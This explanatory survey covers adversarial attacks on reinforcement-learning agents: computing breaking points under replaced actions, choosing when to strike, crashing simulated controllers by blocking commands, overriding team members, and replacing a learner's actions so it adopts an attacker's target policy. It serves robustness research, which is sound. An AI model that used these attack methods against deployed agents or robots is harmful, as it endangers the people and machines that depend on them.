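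The *worst-case breaking point* is the smallest k for which an attacker who never makes more than k disturbances per episode can push the agent below its required probability. The *expected breaking point* is the smallest average number of disturbances per episode with which an attacker can do this. Suppose the walker must stay upright with a probability above 0.5. One replacement is enough to violate this requirement, so the worst-case breaking point is 1. No replacement causes a fall more than 80% of the time, so the attacker needs an average of at least 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 replacements per episode. The attacker can achieve this minimum by attacking every narrow step in 89% of episodes and making no replacements in the rest.

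In an example from the paper, the agent has to reach its goal with probability above 0.4. The worst-case breaking point is 2 and the expected breaking point is 1.1. To achieve the expected figure, the attacker always disturbs the agent in the first state and disturbs it with probability 0.2 in the second. These numbers fit a system in which the first disturbance ruins half of all runs and the rest go on to the second state, where they would succeed if left alone. Disturbing a fifth of those remaining runs would ruin them and lower the success rate to 0.4, with an average of 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 disturbances per run. The worst-case figure would be 2 because one run in ten contains two disturbances.

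For an attacker with a fixed number of replacements, the worst-case figure is the relevant one, because the expected figure can hide rare situations in which a few replacements would be enough. The expected figure still gives a quick check. An attacker who never makes more than k replacements can't average more than k, so an expected breaking point of 1.1 guarantees that one replacement will not be enough.

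A single *linear program*, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear, computes the expected breaking point. Its variables measure how often a run takes each action in each state. The program minimises the sum of the variables for disturbances, while requiring that runs leave no state more often than they enter it and that enough runs end in a bad state. Solving it takes polynomial time, so the problem is in the complexity class P. The attacker doesn't have to keep count of the disturbances, but may have to choose at random, as in the example.

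For the worst case, the method solves one linear program per layer. It uses the values from layer i − 1 to solve layer i, and stops the search if the probability of failure has reached the threshold. As in the recursion for W, the constraints require the value of a state to be at least the value of leaving the action alone and at least the value of any disturbance. Unlike in that recursion, the runs have no last step. A robot may return to the same square with the same budget, so the value of a state can depend on itself, and the program has to solve for all the values in a layer at once.

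This takes time polynomial in the size of the game and in k, so the number of layers is not an obstacle for budgets of five or ten. But k can be enormous compared with the number of digits needed to write it, and there is no general limit on how many disturbances a strategy can withstand. The general result is therefore weaker. It gives an upper limit on the problem's difficulty by placing it in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

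The best attack in the worst-case setting may need memory, but the paper proves that a count of the disturbances left is enough. In one of its examples, the agent chooses the same action in every state and has a breaking point of 3. In one particular state, the successful attacker holds back with three disturbances left but strikes with two or one left. No attacker who always treats that state the same way can break the strategy with three disturbances. The walker's attacker changes in the other direction, striking on a wide first step only when all three replacements are left, so there is no general rule that an attacker with more disturbances left should use them more readily.

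If the agent must eventually reach a goal, an attacker may have to interfere forever to prevent this. Some traps, such as a cupboard the agent can't leave, hold it without further interference. In others, the agent would escape as soon as the disturbances stopped. For the second kind, the paper measures the fraction of steps the attacker must disturb, which is 10/19, or about 53%, in one small example. For bad events such as entering a stairwell, the attacker can stop once the event happens.

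*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* contains proofs and small constructed examples but no experiments. It also assumes that someone has the model or can estimate it from data. The finding that these breaking points are computable is solid, but the paper gives no evidence of how many replacements a realistic agent could withstand or how long the computation would take for a large model.

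### A decision process for the attacker

The recursion for W is closely related to the decision process that McMahan and colleagues build for an attacker facing a fixed policy. Their process has a separate state after each of the four exchanges in a time step, and an attacker who can only replace actions has a real choice at only one of them. The process has four transitions for each step the agent takes, so its discount factor is the fourth root of the agent's.

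They prove that some optimal attack is deterministic and depends only on the current state of this process. The process is at most polynomially larger than the original environment, so ordinary planning finds the attack in polynomial time. If the agent's policy relies on a limited memory of past events, the attacker adds that memory to the state. If the policy is deterministic and the agent sees the true state, the process is simpler, because the attacker always knows what the agent is about to do.

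The process as it stands does not cover a hard budget, because the set of permitted replacements can depend on the current step but not on how many replacements the attacker has already made. In the published procedure, the attacker remembers nothing from earlier steps. An attacker with a budget of five replacements would have to remember how many it has left.

Changing the environment's description solves this. The new description adds the counter b to the state, hidden from the agent, and gives each action a second, "forced" version that has the same effect but lowers b by one. The agent never chooses a forced action. The attacker may substitute one when b is above 0, but must let the agent's choice through when b is 0. The budgeted attack is then an ordinary case of the framework, with B + 1 times as many environment states. The framework's guarantees still apply, so the attacker needs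 no randomness and no memory apart from the counter.

In the paper's experiment, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid in an episode of 20 steps. It gains 1 for each step on which it enters or stays at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. Its best policy earns 3. The attacker can interfere any number of times, but only in the top-right and bottom-left parts of the grid, which nobody monitors. The agent's total was −160 under the best action attack, −100 when the attacker corrupted what the agent saw, and 0 when the attacker changed the agent's actual position. The agent never reached the goal in any of these three cases.

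Replacing actions was the most damaging of the three attacks on this grid, but one layout is weak evidence for a general ranking. The total of −160 amounts to eight lava penalties, so it also reflects a different aim from causing one bad event. An attacker who only wanted the agent to touch the lava could have stopped after the first penalty. The experiment shows what an attacker can do with unlimited access to part of the environment, but not how much of the damage one or two replacements could have caused.

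### Attacks that shift the probabilities

*Probabilistic model checking* is a family of methods for computing the exact probability that a system satisfies a formal requirement. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) uses it to find worst-case attacks. In one example, a warehouse robot must deliver a package without entering hazards such as an open stairwell. Combining the robot's fixed policy with the environment gives a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between states with set probabilities and involves no further decisions. The attacker then changes some of those probabilities.

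In this formulation, the attacker's budget, ε, is the most that any one probability can change. On the square beside the stairs, where a swap raises the probability of going south from about 0.03 to 0.9, an ε of 0.1 allows a rise to only 0.13, which is equivalent to making the swap on about 12% of visits. The budget limits the strength of the interference but not the number of replacements, so the attacker can do this on every visit and at every state within reach. In some versions the attacker can also create transitions that no action would produce, for instance by removing a shelf that blocked the way to a hazard.

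Oakley and colleagues note that an attacker could alter the policy's choices instead of the probabilities, but they leave this aside because such a change is discrete. The W table solves that case. The unfolded model is a Markov decision process, so standard model-checking algorithms can compute the highest probability of reaching a bad state in it.

The continuous version is harder in one respect. The W table can contain a different decision for each step and remaining budget, and the attacker can optimise these one at a time. Oakley and colleagues' attacker picks one set of changes for the whole run, so the same unknown probabilities multiply each other repeatedly. This makes the problem *non-convex* in general, meaning it can have several low points of different depths. Their search method improves a candidate attack step by step and can stop at a low point that isn't the lowest. The attacks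 it finds are real, but worse ones may exist.

They compared two ways of running this search on random grids. One recalculates the probability of success for every candidate attack with PRISM, a model checker. The other uses a program called PARAM to derive a formula for that probability in terms of the attacker's changes, then evaluates that formula for each candidate.

| States | Probabilities the attacker can change | Recalculating | Deriving a formula first |
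|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.35 s | 0.13 s |
| 25 | 10 | 2.4 s | 125 s |
| 100 | 5 | 12 s | 3.1 s |
| 100 | 10 | 24 s | 720 s |
| 225 | 5 | 59 s | Timed out |
| 225 | 20 | 290 s | Timed out |

The formula is faster only on the smaller grids and when the attacker can change only a few probabilities. Recalculating can handle more, but it still takes nearly five minutes on a 15-by-15 grid when the attacker can change 20 probabilities.

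Small changes in a few well-chosen states could sharply reduce the robot's chance of reaching its goal. On a 5-by-5 grid, the robot normally reached the goal within 200 steps more than 95% of the time. An attacker with an ε of 0.3 who controlled five of the 25 states and could add new transitions reduced this almost to zero. An attacker who controlled three states and could only adjust existing transitions reduced it to 85%. The attackers differed in both the number of states they controlled and the changes they could make, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered more. The attacker also succeeds if the robot fails to arrive in time, so the drop does not measure how much more likely the robot became to enter a hazard.

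Oakley and colleagues tested attacks on a 3-by-3 grid where the robot had to reach its goal within six steps and avoid a hazard. They let the attacker control one state at a time and recorded how far the probability of success fell. A state next to a hazard and the central state were valuable to every version of the attacker. The starting state mattered mainly to attackers who could add transitions. When the attacker controlled three states at once, the best attack made the robot less likely to take the final move to the goal and more likely to drift back towards the start. If the attacker could add transitions, the attack also opened a route to a previously unreachable hazard.

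## Choosing the moments to attack without a model

The exact calculation needs the transition probabilities and a table entry for every state. When the agent plays a video game or flies a drone, the attacker rarely knows the probabilities, and a game screen can show far too many images to list. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) formulates the problem as a yes-or-no choice at each of an episode's L steps. That gives $2^L$ possible schedules, which is too many to search, so the paper instead uses a score that is easy to compute at each step and tends to be high when an attack would do the most damage. Much of the later work looks for better scores.

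Many of these attackers pick a moment and a wrong action, then alter the agent's observation until the policy chooses that action. An attacker who can replace actions directly doesn't need to alter the observation, but can use the same rules to pick the moment and the wrong action. The published counts of attacked steps apply to action replacement only if the altered observations reliably produced the intended actions.

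### The gap between the best and worst action

Lin and colleagues' *strategically-timed attack* scores each step by how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

$$c(s_t)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s_t)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s_t)$$

The attacker acts whenever $c(s_t)$, which measures how strongly the agent prefers some actions over others, reaches a fixed threshold β, and steers the agent into the action it least prefers. This requires only the current state and the policy's action probabilities, not knowledge of the environment. The threshold rules out moments when the agent has no strong preference, because changing its action then should do little harm. In Pong, the agent has no preference between moving its paddle up or down while the ball is far away, but it strongly prefers one of them as the ball arrives. In one game, altering the image at step 84 made the agent miss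 the ball, while doing so at step 25 had no effect on the score.

Some agents learn Q-values instead of probabilities. For these, the attacker first converts the values with a *softmax*:

$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/T}}$$

where T, the *temperature*, was 1 in the experiments. The score then depends on the scale of the rewards. If one of four actions is worth 1 and the others 0, the gap is 0.30. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but raises the gap to almost 1, so a threshold that suits one game may fire constantly in another.

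Lin and colleagues tested the attack on five Atari games, using agents trained with the standard algorithms DQN, which learns Q-values, and A3C, which learns action probabilities. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. They didn't try attacking a random 25%, so it is unclear how much the timing mattered. The threshold controls how often the attacker strikes, but it doesn't enforce the cap on the total number of attacks that their problem statement includes.

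*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used a related score, the *entropy* of the action probabilities, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. The attacker could query the policy but not inspect it, and changed only a few pixels of each chosen frame. Attacking about 1% of frames was enough to deceive a DQN agent playing Breakout. Like the preference gap, entropy describes the policy in a single state, not what happens next.

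### Why a strong preference can mislead

Suppose the attacker can replace only one action, and the robot vacuum goes down a hallway before it reaches the stairs. In the hallway it almost always moves forward, because every other move wastes time. At the edge of the stairs it sometimes goes east and sometimes north, because both are good routes.

| Place | Probability of favourite action | Probability of least favourite | Gap | Chance that the worst swap causes a fall on that step |
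|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Edge of the stairs | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.9 |

If β is above 0.96, the attacker never attacks. If it is 0.96 or lower, the attacker uses the swap in the hallway, where the robot turns back for one square and then carries on as before. No value of β makes the attacker wait for the stairs, even though a swap there would make the robot fall nine times out of ten.

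The gap fails here because it doesn't reflect the robot's ability to recover. A gap between accurate Q-values does, since Q includes everything that happens after the action. But Q measures reward, not danger, so an attacker comparing Q-values would still choose the cupboard over the stairs in the earlier example.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw something similar in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. On one recorded drive, the preference gap was large between steps 65 and 95, when the car was on a straight. Their method instead chose steps 105 to 135, when the car was near a corner and harder to control. They explain that the agent earns more reward on the straight, so its preferences are strong there even though a steering mistake does little harm.

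The gap is also useless for choosing when to attack if the policy is deterministic and the attacker sees only the chosen action. That action has probability 1 and every other has probability 0, so every step gets the same score. Sun, Zhang and colleagues add that the rule does not work for agents with continuous actions, such as a steering angle.

### Predicting the damage

Their alternative, the *critical point attack*, simulates the consequences of a swap before deciding whether to make it. The attacker first trains a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step of the real episode, the attacker then does the following:

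1. Predict the state M steps ahead if the agent carries on undisturbed.
2. For every possible sequence of N wrong actions, predict the state M steps ahead if the agent takes those actions and then continues with its own policy.
3. Use a danger score D, chosen by the attacker, to compare the two predictions, and attack if $|D(s'_{t+M})-D(s_{t+M})|$ is above a threshold Δ.

Here $s'$ is the predicted state with the attack and $s$ is the state without it. The agent's own policy controls the steps after the attack, so the prediction includes any attempt to recover within M steps.

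In TORCS, D was the car's distance from the centre of the road, N was 1 and M was 3. The attacker tried 200 steering angles at each step. In most cases, attacking one step made the car crash or lose control. Lin and colleagues' preference-gap attack, tested on an agent restricted to a few steering angles, needed about 80 of the 400 steps in an episode to reduce the reward as much. That comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the preference-gap attack picks the agent's least preferred action, while the critical point attack picks the angle that its model predicts will be most dangerous.

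Sun, Zhang and colleagues also checked the model's predictions by making the same attacks in the simulator. The model identified critical moments with 81.5% accuracy, which is a measure of prediction, not a crash rate or an uplift. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the attacks caused a crash. If four-fifths were harmless, a model that always predicted "safe" would be 80% accurate.

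In Pong and Breakout, the attack needed two steps, and D combined the distance between paddle and ball with the probability that the ball would get past the paddle. The attacker predicted the game's memory contents instead of its images because positions are easier to read from memory.

The method depends on a good danger score. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried using the agent's reward for D, which could have been applied to any task, but predictions of reward became inaccurate when the model looked further ahead. Their formula also takes the absolute difference between the two scores, so a swap that moves a drifting car back to the centre of the road would count as damage. The number of attacks to search also grows quickly with the number of steps. With 200 steering angles, there are 200 single-step attacks and 40,000 two-step ones.

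A fixed Δ causes a separate problem because the attacker compares attacking now with not attacking at all, when the real alternative is to attack later. For example, if the walker's attacker attacked only on narrow paths, it would never use its replacement on a walk where every path is wide.

Lin and colleagues had already used a learned model for a different purpose, in their *enchanting attack*, which leads the agent to a chosen state. This attack is closer to causing a bad event than their timing rule is. A video-prediction model predicts the outcomes of 2,000 action sequences, and the attacker concentrates the search around the 400 that end nearest the target. The attacker then alters the observation to induce the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the next state. For targets less than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five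 games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where random enemies made the future harder to predict.

That attack interferes at every step, so it has no rule for choosing which steps to attack when the budget is limited. Its targets were also states that the experimenters had reached by taking random actions. The success rates therefore measure how well an attacker can steer an agent to an ordinary state, which may be easier or harder than steering it into a crash.

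### A second policy that decides when to strike

An attacker can avoid both the prediction model and the danger score by training a policy to choose when to attack. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues' *antagonist attack*, this policy takes the current state and returns a number p and a wrong action. If p is above 0.5 and the attacker has made fewer than N attacks in the episode, the attacker alters the observation to make the agent take that action. The policy's reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

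| Task | Preference gap | Critical point | Antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 steps | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Breakout | 5 steps | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| TORCS | About 80 steps | 1 step | Not reported |

The antagonist's counts for the Atari games cover one life, not a full game. The preference gap's reported attack rates, 9.0% in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout, also imply episodes of only about 67 and 111 steps. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, the antagonist needed one attacked step to sharply reduce the reward of a one-legged hopper, two for a balancing pendulum, three for a two-legged walker and five for a running robot called HalfCheetah. Each MuJoCo antagonist trained for 8 million frames, so the method requires a simulator or a copy of the agent to practise on.

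Training enforces the cap of N attacks, but the attacker's policy doesn't receive the number of attacks left as an input, so it may waste them on moderately good opportunities. Adding that number and the step number to its inputs would fix this. The policy also learns to reduce the agent's reward rather than to cause the bad event. Rewarding it only when the bad event happens would fix that, but it would make training harder, because an attacker that never causes the event by chance has nothing to learn from.

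In the targeted attack on actions described earlier, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues dealt with this difficulty by rewarding the attacker at each step for how much closer the agent had moved to the attacker's goal, with a penalty if the agent was at its own goal. The attacker trained for 5 million steps with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward includes no penalty for changing actions, so the attacker has no incentive to choose its moments. Adding a penalty for each changed action would create that incentive, as would capping the number of changes and giving the attacker the number remaining as an input.

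They compared attackers who saw the agent's sensor readings with attackers who saw only its commands and the distance to the attacker's goal. In the simpler task, the attackers without sensor readings brought the agent to their goal nearly twice as often. Extra information can't make the best possible attack worse, since the attacker could ignore it, so the difference probably reflects failed training. Four of the five attackers without sensor readings learned to earn high rewards, compared with two of the five with them. Even so, the result suggests that the agent's commands can contain enough information for an effective attack.

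In the harder task, agents that often chose the most extreme commands available were more resistant. This may not help against outright replacement, which overrides a command regardless of how extreme it is.

### Dividing a budget across time and motors

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues also perturb actions directly, and they treat timing as a question of how to divide a total amount of change across steps. Their *myopic* attacker gets an allowance b at every step and can't save any of it for later steps. It calculates which small change to the action would most reduce the agent's expected reward, and makes that change as large as the allowance permits.

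The *look-ahead* attacker has a budget B for a window of H steps. It runs a copy of the agent in a copy of the environment to the end of the window and calculates the change it would make at each step without a budget limit. It then shrinks these changes to fit the budget, applies the first to the real agent, subtracts its size from B and plans again for the rest of the window.

The timing of the attack depends on how the attacker shrinks its planned changes to fit the budget. Suppose it wants to make changes of 0.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over five steps, with a total budget of 2. One version of the attack subtracts the same amount from each change and drops any that fall to zero or below. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the entire budget goes to the second step. A myopic attacker with the same total budget could change each step by at most 0.4. Another version shrinks all the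 changes in proportion, which spreads the attack out. Within each step, the attacker also divides its allowance between the agent's controls.

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues set b to B/H so that both attackers had the same total budget. They attacked an agent in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, using windows of 5 and 10 steps and budgets of 3, 4 and 5. With a budget of 3 over five steps, only the look-ahead attacker did noticeable harm. With a budget of 5, both did, but the look-ahead attacker did much more. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally weakened the attack. At still larger budgets, the look-ahead attacker's advantage shrank because evenly spread changes were also enough to ruin the agent's performance.

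These experiments support saving a budget for the right moment, but only over very short periods. The budget resets at the start of each window and the attacker loses whatever it hasn't used, so it can't save attacks for a danger 100 steps away. The published procedure also simulates the agent taking its own actions rather than the altered ones, so the attacker doesn't foresee how one change will affect the situation in which it makes the next. Replanning at every step partly compensates for this.

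The attacker also estimates the harm from the agent's own network, using either the Q-values or the action probabilities, depending on the agent, as a substitute for reward. It therefore has some of the same problems as the preference gap. In one episode the attacked lander touched down, took off again and hovered until the end, which wasted fuel and lowered the reward but didn't cause a crash. The attacker had concentrated on the up-and-down control and did not attack the left-and-right control after step 270.

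### Finding critical moments in recordings

An attacker who can only watch the agent may still be able to learn which moments matter. In *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict an episode's total reward from its video, with no record of the agent's actions. They then trained a second network, the detector, to hide as many frames as possible while keeping the prediction accurate, and to leave nothing useful in the hidden frames. The detector classifies the frames it keeps as critical.

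In Pong, the detector's choice of frames to attack improved by 50% on a baseline of 30 random frames and by 19% on EDGE, an earlier method that uses information about the agent's actions or policy. The comparison with random frames is useful because it changes the timing while keeping the attack the same, which Lin and colleagues' experiment did not do.

But a frame can predict the result even when an attack can no longer change it. For example, a frame showing the ball behind the paddle perfectly predicts a lost point, but replacing the action then makes no difference. The detector also uses complete recordings, while an attacker in a live episode has to recognise a critical moment before seeing how the episode ends.

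### Crashes from blocked commands

The early results, from 2017 to 2020, mostly come from fairly simple agents playing old video games or controlling simulated robots, and the attackers wanted to reduce reward. Some recent attacks have the same aim. For driving policies, *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) still formulates the timing problem much as Lin and colleagues did, with a yes-or-no variable for each step, a cap on the number of attacked steps and an attack on what the agent observes. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the perturbations at different steps for a long-term aim, which is still to minimise the agent's total reward.

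The attack in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, September 2026) is closer to causing a bad event, because its attacker is trained to crash simulated machines by blocking their control commands. While a command is blocked, the motor repeats the last one that got through, so the attacker is in effect replacing actions. It chooses when to replace them and for how long, but not what the new action is.

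The attacker observes the machine and chooses how many time steps to block. It receives a bonus for a crash and a penalty for blocking, which discourages blocking but sets no hard limit on it. At each step it also receives a reward for moving the machine further from balance, as measured by a *Lyapunov function* V, which falls towards zero as a controller steadies the machine.

Haroon and colleagues tested the attacker on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a drone moving in two dimensions. Each machine had four controllers, three learned and one classical. The trained attacker crashed all twelve combinations in every episode. A *greedy* attacker, which blocks a command whenever doing so would increase V on the next step, did worst against the drone's classical controller, where it failed in 42% of episodes. The trained attacker needed less than half as much blocking time per crash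 there as the greedy one. An attacker on a fixed periodic schedule failed in 97% of episodes against the pendulum's classical controller.

The greedy rule fails because, close to balance, some blocked commands don't increase V immediately but are needed to push the machine out of its stable region later. Haroon and colleagues therefore left their trained attacker free to make them. The same problem applies to other one-step scores.

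They also proved a lower limit on the number of steps an attacker must block. Let $V_0$ be the imbalance at the start, $V_{\text{crit}}$ the level at which a crash becomes possible and $G_1$ the most that one blocked step can multiply the square root of V. Then the number of blocked steps N must satisfy

$$N\geq\frac{\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\log G_1}$$

For the pendulum, V has to grow about 27-fold, and each blocked step can multiply it by at most 1.49. Eight blocked steps can increase it at most 24-fold, so the attacker needs at least nine. An owner can calculate this minimum without running any attack. However, the proof uses a simplified linear model of the machine, and the minimum can be far below what an attack needs in practice. For the drone, the minimum is five steps, but the trained attacker used about 19 on average. A simpler attacker that blocked continuously from the start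 still hadn't reached a 95% crash rate with 80 blocked steps.

The proof also suggests why consecutive blocks work well. Each command that gets through lets the controller reduce V, so for a given N, the proof's upper limit on the imbalance is highest when the blocked steps are all together. That doesn't prove that one continuous block is always the best attack, but the trained attacker used one on both the pendulum and the pole, starting on the first step of every episode. These machines need constant correction, so the attacker had little to gain by waiting.

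When damage builds up and the agent can undo it, the attacker does better to replace actions repeatedly before the agent recovers. With the robot near the stairs, by contrast, the attacker does better to save a single replacement for when the robot reaches the edge.

*World-model* agents learn an internal model of their environment and use it to combine successive observations. *CIVA* (2026) reports that this memory dilutes attacks on single frames, which makes it hard for their effects to build up over a long episode. The memory is less likely to protect against a swapped action, because the action really changes the environment and the agent's later observations reflect that change. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for world-model agents, includes attacks on every nth observation to test how rarely an attacker can interfere and still destabilise them. A fixed schedule like this is a useful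 baseline, because any method that chooses its moments should beat it with the same number of attacks.

### Overriding a few members of a team

In a team of cooperating agents, the attacker must choose which agents to attack as well as when. The other agents may also help the victim, so the team can recover from a replaced action that would have defeated a single agent.

Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who replaces the actions of selected team members up to K times in an episode. The attacker's policy receives the state, the actions the agents have just chosen and the number of attacks left, which the antagonist did not have. When it targets an agent, it replaces that agent's action with the one that has the lowest Q-value for that agent. Yuan and colleagues used an evolutionary method to generate a mixture of such attackers, and trained teams to withstand them.

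*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) argues that teams trained this way learn to rescue a single victim but remain vulnerable if the attacker also targets the rescuers. The paper's attack, designed for games such as StarCraft II, starts by overriding the action of one randomly chosen agent. It then estimates how the other agents would respond and, for the next few steps, overrides the actions of those whose behaviour would change most. In a battle, these might be agents moving to heal or guard the first victim.

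To choose when to begin, the attacker uses a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next 20 steps. For each possible starting time it estimates the total drop in the team's Q-value over the whole sequence of attacks. If $d_t$ is the estimated drop from starting at step t, the attacker starts now with probability

$$P_t=\frac{e^{d_t/T}}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19}e^{d_l/T}}$$

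If all 20 starting times look equally good, this probability is 0.05. Suppose instead that the present moment is better than each of the others by 3 units. With a temperature T of 1, the attacker starts now with probability 0.51. At T = 0.1 it is almost certain to start now, and at T = 10 the probability is 0.07.

This improves on a fixed threshold because the attacker compares attacking now with attacking later. The attacker still doesn't adjust for the number of attacks left and can't detect an opportunity until it is within 20 steps. The attacker also needs the team's value functions, which an outsider would not normally have. A drop in those values measures lost reward.

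Lee, Hwang and colleagues count each attacked step as one unit of budget, however many agents the attacker overrides on that step. Attacking one agent for one step and then two others for three steps therefore uses four units but replaces up to seven actions.

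## How replaced actions teach a learner the attacker's policy

An agent with a fixed policy returns to its normal behaviour when an attacker stops replacing its actions. If the agent is still learning, the attacker can also use the replacements to change what it learns. In Liu and Lai's work, the attacker picks a *target policy*, which specifies one action for every state and step, and replaces actions until the agent chooses that policy by itself.

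Liu and Lai count both the attack cost, which is the total number of replacements, and the *attack loss*, which is the number of steps at which the agent's own choice differed from the target policy, regardless of which action the environment received. The attacker wants both numbers to grow more slowly than T = KH, the total number of steps in K episodes of H steps each.

From the square beside the stairs, the robot vacuum docks in 80% of episodes and falls in 16% if it goes east. If it goes north, it docks in 60% and falls in 1%. Suppose it can also go west, along a narrow strip between two flights of stairs, where it docks in 50% of episodes and falls in 45%. Without an attack, the robot learns to go east, but the attacker wants it to learn to go west.

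### Exchanging two actions

The simplest method is the *exchange attack*. When the robot chooses east, the best action, the attacker sends west, and vice versa. The attacker leaves every other choice alone. The robot records the results of going east under the label "west", so west appears to be worth 0.8 and any efficient learner settles on it.

Once the robot has learned to choose west, it does so on almost every visit to this square, and the attacker must still replace the action each time. After a million visits, the attacker has made close to a million replacements at this square alone, so the total number of replacements grows in proportion to T.

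The exchange attack also does no harm while it lasts. The robot chooses west but travels east, and it falls in 16% of episodes, as before. Liu and Lai consider this a drawback of the attack because the agent's expected reward doesn't change. The robot is in danger if the attacker suddenly stops, because it then goes west when it chooses west.

### Punishing every other choice

The *α-portion attack* avoids both problems by never replacing the target action. If the robot chooses west, it goes west. If it chooses anything else, the attacker sends the worst action with probability α and west with probability 1 − α. The worst action is the one with the lowest expected reward, assuming that the agent follows the target policy afterwards.

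At the stairs, the worst action is south. It sends the robot down them nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves it to go west, so it is worth about 0.05. The robot's choices then appear to have these values:

| Robot's choice | No attack | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West (target) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| East | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.455 |
| North | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.455 |
| South | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.455 |

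West is now the best choice in the robot's experience. The robot's estimate for west is correct, and only its estimates for the other actions are wrong. As the robot learns to avoid those actions, the attacker replaces fewer and fewer of them.

This works only if the target action is better than the worst one, because otherwise the attacker has nothing to punish the agent with. Liu and Lai require this at every state s and step h:

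$$V_h^{\dagger}(s)>\min_a Q_h^{\dagger}(s,a)$$

where † marks values under the target policy. The smallest difference between the two sides, over all states and steps, is the *minimum gap*:

$$\Delta_{\min}=\min_{h,s}\left(V_h^{\dagger}(s)-\min_a Q_h^{\dagger}(s,a)\right)$$

The condition rules out any target policy that chooses the worst action in any state. Strictly, it also rules out the landing, because a robot with one move left and the dock ten squares away gets no reward whichever action it takes. At the square beside the stairs, the gap is 0.45.

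If the condition holds, the target policy is optimal in the world the agent experiences. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. Suppose the target policy is optimal from step h + 1 onwards. At step h, the target action has value $V_h^{\dagger}(s)$. The value of any other choice is a weighted average of $V_h^{\dagger}(s)$ and the lower value of the worst action, so the target action is best at step h too.

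The cost follows from the agent's regret. Each time the agent makes a non-target choice, it gives up at least $\alpha\Delta_{\min}$ in expected reward, compared with the best policy in the world it experiences. Its regret is the expected sum of these sacrifices. If its algorithm guarantees that regret will not exceed R(T), it cannot make many such choices:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cost}]\leq\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Loss}]\leq\frac{R(T)}{\alpha\,\Delta_{\min}}$$

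The cost is no higher than the loss because the attacker acts only when the agent makes a non-target choice. If R(T) is 900 and the minimum gap is 0.45, the agent makes at most 2,000 non-target choices on average with α = 1, and at most 20,000 with α = 0.1. An attacker who knows the environment should therefore set α to 1.

The guarantee requires the agent to explore less and less over time, so it doesn't cover a robot that keeps taking a random action 10% of the time. This robot chooses a non-target action on 7.5% of its visits to the square. On 2.5% of visits that action is already south, so an attacker using α = 1 has to replace the action on the other 5%.

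### Finding the worst action without a model

The α-portion attack requires the attacker to know which action is worst. Liu and Lai's black-box attack, *LCB-H*, learns this during the attack. In each episode, the attacker runs the following procedure:

1. If the agent chooses the target action, let it through and give the step a weight of 1.
2. Otherwise, with probability 1 − 1/H, send the target action and give the step a weight of H/(H − 1).
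3. With the remaining probability of 1/H, send the non-target action that currently looks worst and give the step a weight of 0.
4. After the episode, go back through the steps and update the estimated value of each action the environment received.

The weights are needed because the attacker wants to know what would happen if the agent followed the target policy after a given action, while the recorded episodes only partly follow it. This technique is called *importance sampling*. For step h, the attacker adds the reward at that step to the later rewards multiplied by the product of the later weights:

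$$r_h+\left(\prod_{j=h+1}^{H}w_j\right)\sum_{j=h+1}^{H}r_j$$

The estimate $\hat{Q}_h^{\dagger}(s,a)$ is the average of these numbers over all the times the environment received action a in state s at step h. If the attacker sent a bad action later in the episode, the product is 0, because the target policy would never have produced those later rewards. Episodes in which the attacker steered the agent back to the target policy get a weight slightly above 1, to make up for the episodes with zero weight.

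Setting α to 1/H keeps the product of the correction weights small. In a ten-step episode, each correction has a weight of 10/9, and nine of them multiply to about 2.6. For any H, the product stays below e, about 2.72. If α were one half, each weight would be 2, and nine of them would multiply to 512. The estimate would depend on rare episodes with very large weights and would need far more data. If α were 1, the attacker would never send the target action after a non-target choice, so it would learn nothing about the target policy from those steps.

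To decide which action looks worst, the attacker uses a *lower confidence bound*, which is a cautious low estimate of each action's value:

$$L_h(s,a)=\hat{Q}_h^{\dagger}(s,a)-\left(e(H-h)+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2SAT/p)}{t}}$$

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, t is the number of times the environment has received this action in this state at this step, and p is a small probability that the bounds fail. The attacker sends the non-target action with the lowest L. An action it has rarely tried has a large margin of error and therefore a low L, so the attacker tries it. Repeated tries shrink the margin, and the attacker stops sending actions that turn out to be harmless.

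The margins shrink slowly. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode, 10 billion steps in total and p = 0.01, the margin at the last step falls to 0.6 after about 180 tries. Reaching the same margin at the first step takes about 116,000 tries, because the estimate there includes nine later rewards.

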